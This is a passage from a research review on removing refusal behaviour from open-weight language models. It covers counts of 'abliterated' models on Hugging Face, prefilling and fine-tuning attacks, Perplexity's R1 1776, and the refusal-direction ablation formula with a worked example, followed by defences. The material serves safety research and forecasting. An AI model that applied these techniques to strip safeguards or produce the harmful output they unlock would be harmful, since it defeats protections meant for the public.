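NPR reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, compared with about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker's July figure of more than 6,500 covers models tagged as abliterated, as uncensored or with the name of a removal tool. *IA sans censure (abliterated)*, by the French web developer Guézennec (2026), reports 8,159 models with "abliterated" in their names as of September 23.

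The rise since 2024 is too large to be explained by how the models were counted, but the differences within 2026 are harder to interpret because each count used a different search. All three counts are lower than the 12,360 entries that 10a Labs had found by March with a wider search, and they presumably include many copies. If copies are as common among Guézennec's 8,159 as in the 10a Labs census, about 2,400 are first-hand models.

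The totals also depend on what Hugging Face permits. Its content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, according to Stokel-Walker, but a model with its refusals removed wasn't necessarily designed for any of these. The policy also requires uploaders to reduce the risk that their content will be used to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, and lets the company remove content or suspend accounts (ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*). Hugging Face says it moderates by weighing the tensions in each context.

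Hugging Face's enforcement of the policy can look inconsistent. In early October 2026, it removed an uncensored version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Other people's models advertised for attacks stayed up, as did another uncensored GLM-5.3 by the same maker, which users could download only after accepting conditions. Hugging Face didn't tell Stokel-Walker why it had treated them differently. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face has since drawn more attention to how the company applies the policy.

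An evaluator who searches a year after a forecast's deadline may miss a qualifying model that was published on time but has since been removed. One redistributor with 936 compressed copies in the 10a Labs census had disappeared from the site by the time the study came out. The safest course is to save dated records of model cards throughout the forecast period. Forecasters should also state whether a model counts if the platform removes it a day after publication. Other sites may still have a copy of a removed model, since Lin and colleagues found a third of their uncensored models on at least one of five other platforms.

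### Handling the material safely

Testing these models produces the harmful text that their originals would have refused to write. An evaluator can run them on a machine without internet access, encrypt the replies, and limit who can read them. Some replies might be illegal to create or possess, so the test should leave out requests likely to produce them. Most analyses need only the labels and scores, so the evaluator can delete the replies after the labels are checked.

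Sokhansanj was more open and published the test requests, the model names and the raw replies. This lets other researchers check every label, but it also gives everyone the harmful replies and a ranking of models by how readily they comply. Lin and colleagues privately told Hugging Face and the five other platforms what they had found, and two of those platforms promised to improve their services. Lin's team also planned to release its list of uncensored models and a collection of harmful requests and replies.

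Results for groups of models are enough for most purposes. An evaluator can publish the search method, the number of models at each stage, and refusal rates by original model and technique, without naming individual uncensored models or their makers. Each group needs to be large enough that readers can't identify the models in it. Vetted reviewers can still check the work if the evaluator gives them access to the list of models and a sample of replies under the same restrictions.

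## Fine-tunes that remove refusal, on purpose or by accident

To make a model refuse less, people can fine-tune it on conversations in which an assistant answers every request. Training makes each token of those answers more probable, and surprisingly little training is needed to change the model's behaviour. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment.

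### How the opening words control a reply

The researchers gave 330 harmful requests to the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2. It began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same requests. When the researchers started each of the base model's replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", that share fell to 2.1%. The base model had presumably learned from ordinary text that people who open with an apology rarely go on to give instructions, so safety training can get most of its effect by teaching a model to open with an apology.

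The chat model almost never produced harmful content when it wrote its own opening, but it did so 42.1% of the time when Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer.

The probability of a whole answer is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that opening. Suppose a model gives a compliant opening with a probability of 0.001 and, after that opening, finishes the harmful answer with a probability of 0.6. It will give the full answer 0.06% of the time. If fine-tuning raises the first probability to 0.9 and doesn't change the second, the model will give the full answer 54% of the time. Training also concentrates on the opening by default, because larger errors generally lead to larger corrections. The error for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. This is 6.9 for a token with a probability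 of 0.001 but only 0.7 for one with a probability of 0.5.

To watch this happen, the researchers fine-tuned the chat model on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The share of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six, and the model's predictions for the first few tokens of a reply changed most. In another experiment, they trained on the same kind of data but penalised changes to the early tokens, most heavily the first five. The model then gave harmful replies 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. This is good evidence that changes to the opening cause the loss of refusals. The penalty offers little protection for an open-weight model, because outsiders who fine-tune it can leave the penalty out.

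Qi and colleagues trace the shallowness to how developers train models to refuse. People who write example replies don't write half of a harmful answer and then decline to finish it. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with an apology almost never produces the start of a harmful answer, so the scoring procedure has nothing to penalise.

Developers can train a model's refusals to reach deeper into a reply. After further training on 256 examples in which a reply starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal, the Llama 2 model continued a five-token harmful opening only 2.8% of the time. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a similar gain from changing the order in which a model sees its safety examples. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of an unsafe reply, the new order suppressed the unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did. Next year's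 models may therefore have deeper safety training than Llama 2 had. But deeper training doesn't guarantee resistance to fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on harmful examples still broke the deepened Llama 2, although in several cases less completely.

Shallowness describes what a model writes, but its internal calculations can look quite different. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) interrupted harmful replies with the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, then examined the model's internal state at that point. The state clearly separated harmful replies from harmless ones, and the separation grew as the reply went on. A model can evidently continue a harmful answer even while its internal state strongly indicates that the text is harmful.

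### Uncensored models since 2023

Uncensored chat models first became popular in spring 2023. Versions of WizardLM, a chat model from a group at Microsoft, were among the best known. The developer of these versions deleted the refusals from WizardLM's training conversations and trained a base model on the rest. The base model had no safety training to remove, so these versions are evidence that refusals come from the training data, but not that further training can remove them.

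In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 with a chat version that already refused some requests, which gave outsiders refusal behaviour to remove. The census in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* shows a jump in uncensored models around then, another after Mistral's releases that autumn, and the fastest growth in late 2024. By August 2025 the growth had slowed, perhaps because developers were releasing fewer notable original models.

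After March 2025, the share of uncensored models made from Alibaba's Qwen rose from 16.6% to 32.1%, while the share made from Microsoft's Phi fell from 3.5% to 1.4%. Sokhansanj suggests that Phi's refusals may be harder to remove. But falling interest in Phi could also explain its smaller share, and nobody has counted failed attempts to remove its refusals.

### Sokhansanj's compliance test

Sokhansanj also ran 20 modified models and five originals on 50 unsafe requests. To choose the modified models, a script ranked candidates within each family by size, gave extra weight to recent releases, and kept those that could run on local hardware. All but two of the 20 have between 14 and 42 billion parameters, and none has about 8 billion, the most common size in the census.

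DeepSeek's R1 model drafted the requests, and Sokhansanj revised them by hand. He avoided the well-known test sets because makers of uncensored models may have trained on them. Some requests ask for serious help with crime, such as a script for defrauding elderly people. Others would break only Chinese rules, such as a request for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty. Many developers would be happy for a model to write that poem. GPT-5 labelled the replies, and its labels closely matched Sokhansanj's own on a sample. Both full and partial compliance counted as compliance.

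Compliance varied widely between models around the averages given earlier, with standard deviations of 11.4 points for the modified models (average 80.0%) and 12.0 points for the originals (average 19.2%). Only 3.2% of the modified models' replies were errors or nonsense, so most of the remaining non-compliance came from models that could still write sensibly. A typical modified model in this sample would not meet a forecast of at most 10% refusals, although the most compliant one answered nearly everything. Compliance with requests for harmful instructions rose from almost nothing to more than 75%. The increase was smallest for requests for biased content, possibly because the models' makers cared less about those.

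One original model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, already complied with 39% of the requests, while the other four averaged about 14%. An uncensored version of the DeepSeek model complied more often than the original but ranked in the lower half of the modified models. Only the increase above 39% is due to the modification.

The same correction is impossible for most of the sample because, judging by the names, only four of the 20 modified models have their exact original among the five unmodified models that Sokhansanj tested. The 60.8-point gap is a difference between two groups of models and may not equal the average effect of modification. If the missing originals also complied with 39% of requests, the average effect would be about 45 points. Two of the modified models are uncensored versions of WizardLM, which probably had no refusals to remove.

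Sokhansanj concludes that modification works equally well at all sizes. One model with 14 billion weights came sixth, ahead of many larger ones, so a model doesn't have to be large to lose most of its refusals. But the models also differ in family and method, and 20 models are too few to separate these influences, so a moderate effect of size could easily go unnoticed.

The four matched pairs can show that modification raised compliance from a known starting point. The other 16 models show that highly compliant models are available to the public, but none can count as evidence of reachability until its original is also tested. The test offers limited evidence about fine-tuning because 15 of the 20 names include the word "abliterated". Several of the most compliant models combined methods. The top one was a merge, and others were trained further after their weights were edited.

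### Refusals lost by accident

People who make uncensored models tend to publish the ones that worked. This selection bias is much smaller for models fine-tuned to write code, speak German or answer customers, since their makers weren't trying to reduce refusals and probably never measured them.

Laboratory experiments show that such ordinary training can weaken safeguards. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) attribute this to forgetting, meaning that a model trained on something new can lose earlier skills that the new data doesn't exercise. They taught Llama 2 and Mistral models to refuse, then trained them on mathematics, code or recognising the sentiment of short texts. Harmful compliance rose in each case. Mixing stored safety examples into the new training preserved refusals better, but a hobbyist who isn't thinking about safety has no reason to do this.

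The loss may not be gradual. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 examples from Dolly, a public collection of harmless instructions and answers. They also made a deliberately harmful version of the model, so that they could measure how far the harmless training moved the weights in the same direction:

movement at step t = (θ_t − θ_0) · v / ‖v‖, where v = θ_harmful − θ_0

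During fine-tuning, as the distance between the model's weights and their starting values grew from 0 to 6.0, a safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The weights then moved more slowly, but the score fell below 1. If other models behave like this, a light fine-tune that leaves refusals intact is poor evidence that a slightly longer one would do the same.

Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, tested whether this happens to models that people publish. They chose six small chat models from Google, Meta and Microsoft and two popular community fine-tunes of each. They gave every model 2,400 prompts, many designed to provoke abuse, and used a classifier to count hateful replies.

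Two of the 12 community models were uncensored on purpose. Among the other ten, the share of toxic replies rose in six and fell in four. A fair coin lands heads at least six times in ten tosses 38% of the time, so this split is no evidence that fine-tuning generally moves toxicity in one direction. The average rise was 1.5 percentage points, and about four-fifths of it came from two models, one based on Phi-3 that went from 3.5% to 10.0% and one based on Gemma that went from 1.1% to 6.7%. Most of the other changes were small enough to be noise. None of the makers had published a safety evaluation, so they probably didn't use safety results to decide what to release.

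Hawkins and colleagues also fine-tuned the six originals themselves, on the full Dolly collection of 15,000 examples. Toxicity rose by at least 2.5 percentage points in five of them. The six models started between 0.6% and 6.3% and ended between 5.8% and 8.8%. Forgetting explains some of this well. Toxicity in Google's Gemma-2-2B rose from 0.6% to 6.0%, close to its base model's 6.6%, as if the model had lost the effects of the developer's later training. But the older Gemma-2B reached 8.8%, well above its base model's 5.0%, so the new data must also have contributed.

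Toxicity and refusal are different behaviours, however. An abliterated Gemma-2-2B, modified to remove its refusals, produced toxic text only 0.8% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the original. The study is good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning can undo part of a developer's safety work, but its figures cannot be converted into refusal rates.

A later study comes closer to measuring refusals. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) examined 14 public models with 1 to 2 billion weights. Three are developers' own releases, including a base model, and the other 11 are fine-tunes. Two fine-tunes are deliberately unsafe, and the other nine have ordinary purposes. The safety score below is 100 minus the percentage of harmful requests that a model complied with, averaged over five test sets.

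| Purpose of the fine-tune | Original | Change in safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, using a content-safety dataset | Llama-3.2-1B | −14.2 |
| Competitive programming | Qwen3-1.7B | −13.5 |
| Function calling (writing commands for other software) | Llama-3.2-1B | −5.7 |
| Code generation | Llama-3.2-1B | −3.1 |
| Assessing cyber threats | Llama-3.2-1B | −2.0 |
| Generating calls to online services | Llama-3.2-1B | −1.1 |
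| Screening other models' content | Qwen3-1.7B | +0.5 |
| Step-by-step instruction following | Llama-3.2-1B | +6.2 |
| Tool use | Qwen3-1.7B | +18.5 |
| *Deliberate: refusal removal* | Llama-3.2-1B | −1.9 |
| *Deliberate: training on harmful replies* | Qwen3-1.7B | −2.7 |

The nine ordinary fine-tunes lost 1.6 points on average. Leaving out the tool-use model would raise the average loss to 4.1 points, so the figure depends heavily on which models were in the study. Han and Takahashi report a mean loss of 4.9 points for the Llama group, but that mean includes the base model, which never had the chat model's training and so couldn't lose it. The six ordinary Llama fine-tunes lost 3.3 points on average.

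The purpose stated on a model card was a poor guide to the result. The largest loss was in a model whose maker had used a content-safety dataset from Nvidia's Aegis series. These datasets contain both safe and unsafe text, and Wang and colleagues used unsafe examples from one of them to create one of their deliberately harmful models. The tool-use model gained 18.5 points, but its score for accepting harmless requests fell by 29.7, so it seems to have become more reluctant in general.

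Oddly, the two deliberately unsafe models lost less than several of the accidental cases. Their makers may have done a poor job, or the test may be insensitive. The three judge models often disagreed, and every tested model received an instruction to refuse unsafe requests, which could have hidden some of the damage. The original Llama model also scored only 55.8, so it had fewer refusals to lose than a well-defended model would.

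Checks on larger models found no consistent loss either. Four fine-tunes of an 8-billion-parameter Llama averaged 1.4 points higher on safety than the original model, and four of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen averaged 2.3 points lower than theirs. Some of those fine-tunes were also meant to remove refusals. Average scores for knowledge and reasoning fell by 8 to 13 points in all four groups of models, so fine-tuning reduced ability more consistently than it reduced refusals.

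Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models with varied purposes, so their averages don't represent Hugging Face as a whole, but they didn't select the ordinary models for having become unsafe. Together with the laboratory results, these cases support the claim that fine-tuning on harmless data can unintentionally increase harmful compliance. They don't support the stronger claim that it leads to near-total compliance, since the two models with the largest accidental losses still had safety scores of about 42 and 51, far from refusing only 10% of harmful requests.

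### Perplexity's R1 1776

Companies also remove refusals, and sometimes explain how they did it. DeepSeek's R1, a model with 671 billion weights that reasons step by step before it answers, often declined to answer questions on subjects censored in China or repeated the Communist Party's position. In 2025 Perplexity, an American company that makes an AI search engine, released R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had trained to discuss those subjects.

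This censorship seems to have come largely from R1's later training. *R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 prompts that R1 censored and gave them to DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training. V3 censored only 13.4% of them. Choosing prompts that R1 had censored exaggerates the difference, but probably not enough to explain such a wide gap.

Perplexity's experts listed about 300 censored topics and built a multilingual classifier that picked out 40,000 user prompts about them, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from DeepSeek R1*. deeplearning.ai's *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* describes how the company then produced factual answers with step-by-step reasoning and fine-tuned R1 on them. In the *R1 1776* model card, Perplexity says it tested the fine-tuned model on more than 1,000 examples, using human annotators and judge models, and found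 that its mathematics and reasoning were as good as before.

In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested a smaller, 70-billion-weight version of R1 1776. A fixed list of questions can miss topics its author didn't think of, so they wrote a program to find such topics. The program starts the model's reply with words that lead the model to list forbidden topics, then checks each topic separately with ordinary requests. A topic counts as forbidden if the model fails to help at least half the time. On a model whose safety training data is public, the program found about five-sixths of the topics the developer had trained that model to refuse.

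The 70-billion-weight R1 1776 showed no political censorship at full precision, but when Rager and colleagues ran a version compressed to 8 bits per weight, refusals in line with the Chinese Communist Party's position came back. Perplexity's training may have suppressed the old behaviour so weakly that small rounding errors could restore it, though one model isn't enough to establish that. An evaluator who tested only the compressed copy would have wrongly concluded that the fine-tune had failed. Lin and colleagues found that compressed copies usually behave much like their sources, but this case is a reason to test the maker's own upload as well.

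R1 1776 still refused requests about fraud, harassment and human trafficking, so removing one kind of refusal needn't remove the others. Much of the political knowledge was probably in R1 from the start. When Rager's team supplied the first few words of its reasoning, the original R1 described the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests in detail. At least on that subject, training on Perplexity's factual answers would have made existing knowledge accessible more than it added new knowledge.

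R1 1776 therefore supports the narrow claim that fine-tuning can remove a chosen group of refusals from a capable model. Independent evidence covers the 70-billion-weight version, but the claim for the full-sized model rests on Perplexity's own tests. If those tests are right, 40,000 examples were enough for the full-sized model. The minimum could be far lower, since Perplexity was trying to cover 300 topics thoroughly and had no reason to look for the smallest dataset that would work.

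## Removing refusal by editing the weights along one direction

Refusal-direction ablation, or abliteration, requires only some harmful requests, some harmless ones and a short calculation, whereas fine-tuning requires training on example answers. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method and tested it on 13 chat models from five families, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights.

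### Finding the direction and projecting it out

While a model processes text, it keeps a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. Each layer in turn adds to the numbers in this list, and the final list determines the probabilities for the next token. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, the list has 5,120 numbers. They specify a point in a 5,120-dimensional space, just as two numbers specify a point on a sheet of paper.

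Arditi and colleagues averaged a model's activations over harmful requests, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted:

r = (average activation on harmful requests) − (average activation on harmless requests)

Dividing r by its length gives r̂, a direction of length 1. To find how much of an activation x lies along this direction, multiply the matching numbers in r̂ and x and add up the results, which mathematicians write as r̂ᵀx. The projection subtracts that part:

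x′ = x − r̂r̂ᵀx

Suppose the harmless average is (2, 1) and the harmful average is (2.6, 1.8). The difference is (0.6, 0.8), which already has length 1, so it is r̂. For the activation (2, 1), r̂ᵀx is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so the projection subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6). For (2.6, 1.8), r̂ᵀx is 3, so the projection subtracts (1.8, 2.4) and also leaves (0.8, −0.6). The two averages are now the same, so later layers can no longer use the difference between them.

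A person can make this change permanent by applying the same subtraction to every table of weights, W, that adds to the activations:

W′ = W − r̂r̂ᵀW

The output of such a table is a weighted sum of its columns, so if no column has a component along r̂, no output has one either. Arditi and colleagues show that editing the weights this way is equivalent to removing the direction continuously while the model runs.

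The edit made most of the models far more compliant. On 159 harmful requests, the 7-billion-weight Qwen chat model gave harmful answers 7.0% of the time before the edit and 79.2% after it. For the smallest Llama 2 chat model, the share rose from zero to only 22.6%, but this test included Meta's default system prompt, a standing instruction with safety guidelines. Without that prompt, the edited model gave harmful answers 79.9% of the time. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave the system prompt out, so forecasters need to state whether the test will include it.

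Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Since removing the direction suppresses refusal and adding it produces refusal, the direction must influence refusal, not merely result from it. It is less clear what the direction represents, and Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it could stand for "harm" or "danger". They call their work "more of an existence proof" than a study of how best to find the direction.

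### Why the ability to comply was already there

Ablation doesn't teach a model anything about the tasks it stops refusing. The calculation of r̂ uses harmful requests but no answers to them, and for Qwen2.5-14B it produces only 5,120 numbers, or about 10 kilobytes at 16 bits each. If the edited model gives correct instructions for a task, the knowledge must have been in the released weights. This is stronger evidence of a suppressed ability than correct instructions from a model fine-tuned on harmful answers, because some of that model's knowledge could have come from the fine-tuning data.

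The results of general ability tests fit this account. For the largest model in each family, scores on a broad knowledge test changed by between −1.4 and +0.1 points. Scores on a test of whether models avoid repeating common falsehoods fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, perhaps because some of its questions cover topics close to what models learn to refuse, such as stereotypes and conspiracy theories.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, used the Allen Institute's published intermediate versions of OLMo-3 to follow when each part of this behaviour develops. The directions that carry moral content were almost in their final form by the end of pretraining, and later training rotated them once, by about 40 degrees. The refusal direction was largely new, with a cosine of 0.155 to its nearest equivalent in the base model (1 means the same direction and 0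 means perpendicular). Removing it cut the refusal rate from 25% to zero and left the model's moral judgements almost unchanged. The low initial refusal rate makes this an easy case, but the result suggests that developers add refusal late and that it is separate from much of what the model has learned about right and wrong.

However, a model's existing ability may be weak. According to Young's summary, David and Gervais found that projecting out one direction raised a model's unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, but raised its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50.

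### One direction, several or many

The title of Arditi and colleagues' paper makes a stronger claim than their edit requires. The edit works if removing one direction is enough to stop refusals, even if other directions would work just as well or different kinds of refusal depend on different directions.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) challenged the idea that refusal depends on a single direction in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. They used an optimisation procedure, rather than subtracting averages, to search for directions whose removal stops refusals but changes little else. In Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found cones of such directions with up to five dimensions. Any direction inside a cone affects refusal, although the weakest ones became much less effective as the number of dimensions grew. Larger Qwen models supported cones with more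 dimensions, possibly because their activations are longer lists of numbers with more room for separate directions.

Two perpendicular directions can still be parts of one mechanism. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one, the other often weakened in later layers, since those layers calculate new values from what remains. They therefore looked for directions that stay equally strong when the others are removed. They found several, and removing any one of them stopped some refusals. In a small Gemma 2 model, removing four or more together worked better than removing only the original direction, the difference between averages. This is good evidence for more than one mechanism. However, the search always aimed for the kind of reply that models gave with the original direction already removed, so some of the new directions may affect the same mechanism in different ways.

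In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and related responses. Some were responses to harmful requests, and others were responses to incomplete questions or tasks that a language model can't perform. Each kind had its own direction, and the cosine between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. At a cosine of 0.5, removing one direction leaves √(1 − 0.5²), or 87%, of the other's length, so an edit aimed at one kind of refusal could easily miss another.

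In a common test on three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, removing a direction taken from general safety refusals reversed only 1.8% to 14.1% of refusals. Removing a direction calculated from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal reversed 69.5% to 87.1%. Joad and colleagues conclude that the kinds share a substantial core. They also report that removing the safety direction eliminated most refusals on safety tests, which is hard to reconcile with its poor result in the common test. The mixed direction's success is more useful to a forecaster because it means one edit can suppress many kinds of refusal even when their directions differ.

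Adding any of the 11 directions made models refuse both harmless and harmful requests more often. Joad and colleagues compare this to a single control knob. Which direction was added mainly affected the style of refusal, which ranged from a moral objection to a terse statement of confusion. Their main results come from settings so strong that the models refused nearly everything, which would make differences between directions hard to see. However, they describe the same pattern at weaker settings.

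*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) supports the original claim for safety refusals. In a Llama model with 8 billion weights and a Qwen model with 3 billion, removing one direction was enough, and removing up to four more brought little improvement. But when the models were instructed to refuse every request, removing even five directions failed. The Llama model kept refusing, and the Qwen model became incoherent. The two kinds of refusal can use almost the same words, but they evidently depend on different internal calculations.

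Models also seem to represent harmfulness separately from refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, by Zhao and colleagues (2025), reports a harmfulness direction at the end of the user's request and a refusal direction just after it. According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), the harmfulness signal can remain strong when a jailbreak suppresses refusal. An ablated model may therefore still represent a request as harmful while answering it.

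Much of the disagreement goes away if the directions work partly in series, like links in a chain. Removing any one of several directions could then be enough to stop refusals, even though refusal uses all of them. If they worked entirely in parallel, an edit would have to remove every one. The gain from removing several directions together suggests that refusal is at least partly parallel in some models.

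An edit at one point may be less decisive in models that reason in writing before they answer. Reblitz-Richardson found that the written reasoning of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b can turn a refusal into compliance or the reverse.

### Whether newer models resist more

The developer of a newer editing method claimed in 2026 that standard ablation usually works on older models but is often badly inadequate on the latest ones. If this were true in general, forecasters should expect future models to keep more of their refusals after ablation. Young tested the claim on five pairs of models, each pairing an older release with one from the same family that came out 9 to 23 months later.

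The study compares direction-based and optimisation-based edits. Direction-based edits estimate one or more refusal directions and project them out. Young used three of these on every pair: the basic difference between averages, a version that also preserves the size of the weights, and one that removes several directions. A fourth, used only on the smallest pair, estimates the direction from a different representation of the activations. The newer method is optimisation-based. It adjusts each selected table of weights so that its outputs on harmful requests resemble those on harmless ones, while keeping the outputs on harmless requests fixed. It can make a more complex change to each table than projecting out directions does, so it doesn't depend on refusal lying along a few directions.

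Each combination of model and method had the same nominal search budget and the same limit on how far the edit could shift the model's first-word predictions on harmless requests. Young then gave the 42 edited models 972 harmful requests not used in the search, and an automatic judge labelled the refusals. The middle columns below show the newer model's remaining refusal rate minus the older one's, in percentage points, so a positive number means the newer model kept more refusals. The last column shows the lowest refusal rate any of these edits reached.

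| Older and newer model | Direction-based edits, average | Optimisation-based edit | Lowest refusal rate, older and newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | +10.7 | +34.4 | 3.9%, 14.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | +4.7 | −26.0 | 26.6%, 0.6% |
| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | +36.9 | −2.5 | 3.6%, 10.8% |
| Mistral-Small-2409, Mistral-Small-3.2 | −1.2 | −0.7 | 3.7%, 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | +17.3 | +14.2 | 4.7%, 18.0% |

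The change ranged from −1 to +37 points after direction-based edits and from −26 to +34 after the optimisation-based edit. The developer's claim fits the OLMo pair best, because the newer model resisted direction-based edits but not the optimisation-based one. In the larger Qwen pair, the optimisation-based edit lost more of its effect than the direction-based edits did, the opposite of what the claim implies. The Mistral pair hardly changed under either kind of edit.

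After direction-based edits, the refusal rate averaged 12.8 points higher on the newer model across the four larger pairs, but with only four pairs the 95% interval runs from −13.9 to +39.5. Newer models could therefore be harder to edit, easier to edit or about the same. None of the four newer models had a higher refusal rate than its older counterpart under every method. In the larger Qwen pair, for instance, the newer model's refusal rate was 26.9 points higher after the basic edit but 4.7 points lower after the edit that removes several directions.

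Some of the apparent rises in refusal are also uncertain. Three of the newer models already refused more than their predecessors before any edit, and repeat searches can give quite different refusal rates. Only OLMo's rise under direction-based edits clearly exceeded this variation by both methods of estimating it, and that result depends on the variation being no larger than estimated. Gemma's small rise came partly from one edit that failed altogether. Without that edit, the newer Gemma refused 1.1 points less than its predecessor.

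A model's architecture can protect its refusals from this edit without any change in safety training. In both Gemma and both OLMo models, the output of an edited table passes through a step that rescales each number separately before it is added to the activation. This rescaling can bring back some of the removed direction. In the toy case, the edit leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no part along (0.6, 0.8). If the next step doubles the second number, the result is (0.8, −1.2), whose part along (0.6, 0.8) is 0.48 − 0.96 = −0.48.

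When Young corrected one of the edits for this rescaling, refusal fell by a further 19.9 points on Gemma-4-31B and 7.5 points on Olmo-3.1, compared with 4.2 and 3.1 points on their predecessors. Part of the newer models' resistance to that edit therefore came from their architecture, although the correction also reduced Gemma-4-31B's general ability substantially. The gap between the two OLMo models shrank only from 61.4 to 57.0 points, so something else must explain most of it. Later layers might compensate for the missing direction, or the newer model's safety training might have spread refusal more widely, but Young didn't measure either effect.

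The table's last column matters most for forecasting, because reachability depends on the best available edit, not the average one. The lowest refusal rate was higher for the newer model in four pairs, but the difference in the Mistral pair was trivial, and choosing the best of several results favours lucky runs. Of the newer models, only Gemma and Mistral fell below a 10% pass mark. The others may still be reachable, since other people have published versions of Qwen3.8-27B and Olmo-3.1 that refused far less often than Young's best edits. The Olmo-3.1 version refused only 0.7% of the time.

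### Safety built in during pretraining

If refusal is easy to remove because developers add it late, introducing safety earlier might make it harder to remove. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, tested this on six variants of SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model. The variants differ in how their developers prepared the pretraining data:

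- one used the raw data
- one used only text that classifiers rated as safe
- one added unsafe text rewritten as educational or cautionary material
- one also had tags marking harmful content
- one had the rewritten text and example refusals, but no tags
- one combined all of these

Agnihotri and colleagues gave each variant 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests, before and after removing one direction from its activations. They edited the activations while the model ran and didn't change the stored weights.

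Before the edit, the variant with rewritten text but no tags or example refusals refused more harmful requests than any other variant, but it lost many of those refusals afterwards. Adding either tags or example refusals reduced the loss. The variant with both lost the least and still refused most harmful requests after the edit. Refusal rates before the edit would therefore have been a poor guide to which variant would best keep its refusals.

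The result supports spreading safety through the training data as a defence against this edit only. With 50 requests, a refusal rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so small differences between variants could be due to chance. All six variants are also versions of one small model.

The edit may be a weak test. As Agnihotri and colleagues describe it, the procedure first subtracts each group's own average from its activations, then takes the direction in which the remaining values vary most. In the toy case, this would turn both the harmful average and the harmless average into (0, 0), erasing the difference that Arditi and colleagues' method uses. Editing along the chosen direction still suppressed many refusals in several models, including Llama 3.3 and GLM-4. But a variant that kept refusing after this edit might not after a better-aimed one, and the same is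 true of Qwen3, which lost no refusals in this study. Neither result is evidence about fine-tuning, which the study didn't test.

### Defences that spread refusal out

Developers can also try to protect refusals after pretraining. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) offers an explanation for why refusal is so concentrated in one direction. In an OLMo-2 model with 1 billion weights, that direction largely reflected how training had changed the model's activations to produce the first word of a refusal. If most example refusals begin the same way, training keeps pushing in similar directions. Varied openings can spread these changes out and make ablation less effective. This fits the finding by Qi and colleagues that safety training mostly changes the first few words of a reply. However, Labunets's result comes from a single small model, and Young mentions it only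 as a possible explanation for the newer OLMo's resistance.

Young's review of published defences includes several with large effects. Abu Shairah and colleagues (2025) trained models on extended refusals, which spread the refusal signal across more of the reply. Ablation then reduced refusal by at most 10%, compared with 70% to 80% in ordinary models. Yu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B while the attack was under way and cut the success rate of ablation from 53% to 10%. Xie and colleagues (2025) removed the refusal direction at random during training, so that the model learned to rebuild its refusals without it, and cut the attack's success by about 95%.

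Other defences hide the direction. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) planted decoy directions that distort the calculated difference between averages, which cut the success rate of an attack on Llama-3-8B from 88.7% to 18%. Russinovich (2026) accepted that outsiders would remove the refusals and trained the model to give false answers to most dangerous requests once they did. This defence would look like a complete failure on a test that counted only refusals, even if the answers were useless.

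These figures come from different models and different attacks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Resistance to an attack also doesn't prove that refusal has spread across many directions. Lan and colleagues (2026) found that adversarial safety training of a model with 7 billion weights moved refusal to an earlier layer but left it concentrated in a few directions, so an attacker who found those directions might still remove it easily.

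Defences also tend to look stronger against one fixed attack than against an attacker who tries many. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested defences meant to stop harmful fine-tuning on Llama-3.1-8B. They tried 96 simple ablations on each defended model, and the most successful worked 79% to 98% of the time, compared with 99% on the undefended model. These defences weren't designed to stop ablation, but an outsider who wants to remove refusals can choose any method. Young recommends also testing defences built around the refusal direction against optimisation-based edits, since those don't need to find the direction.

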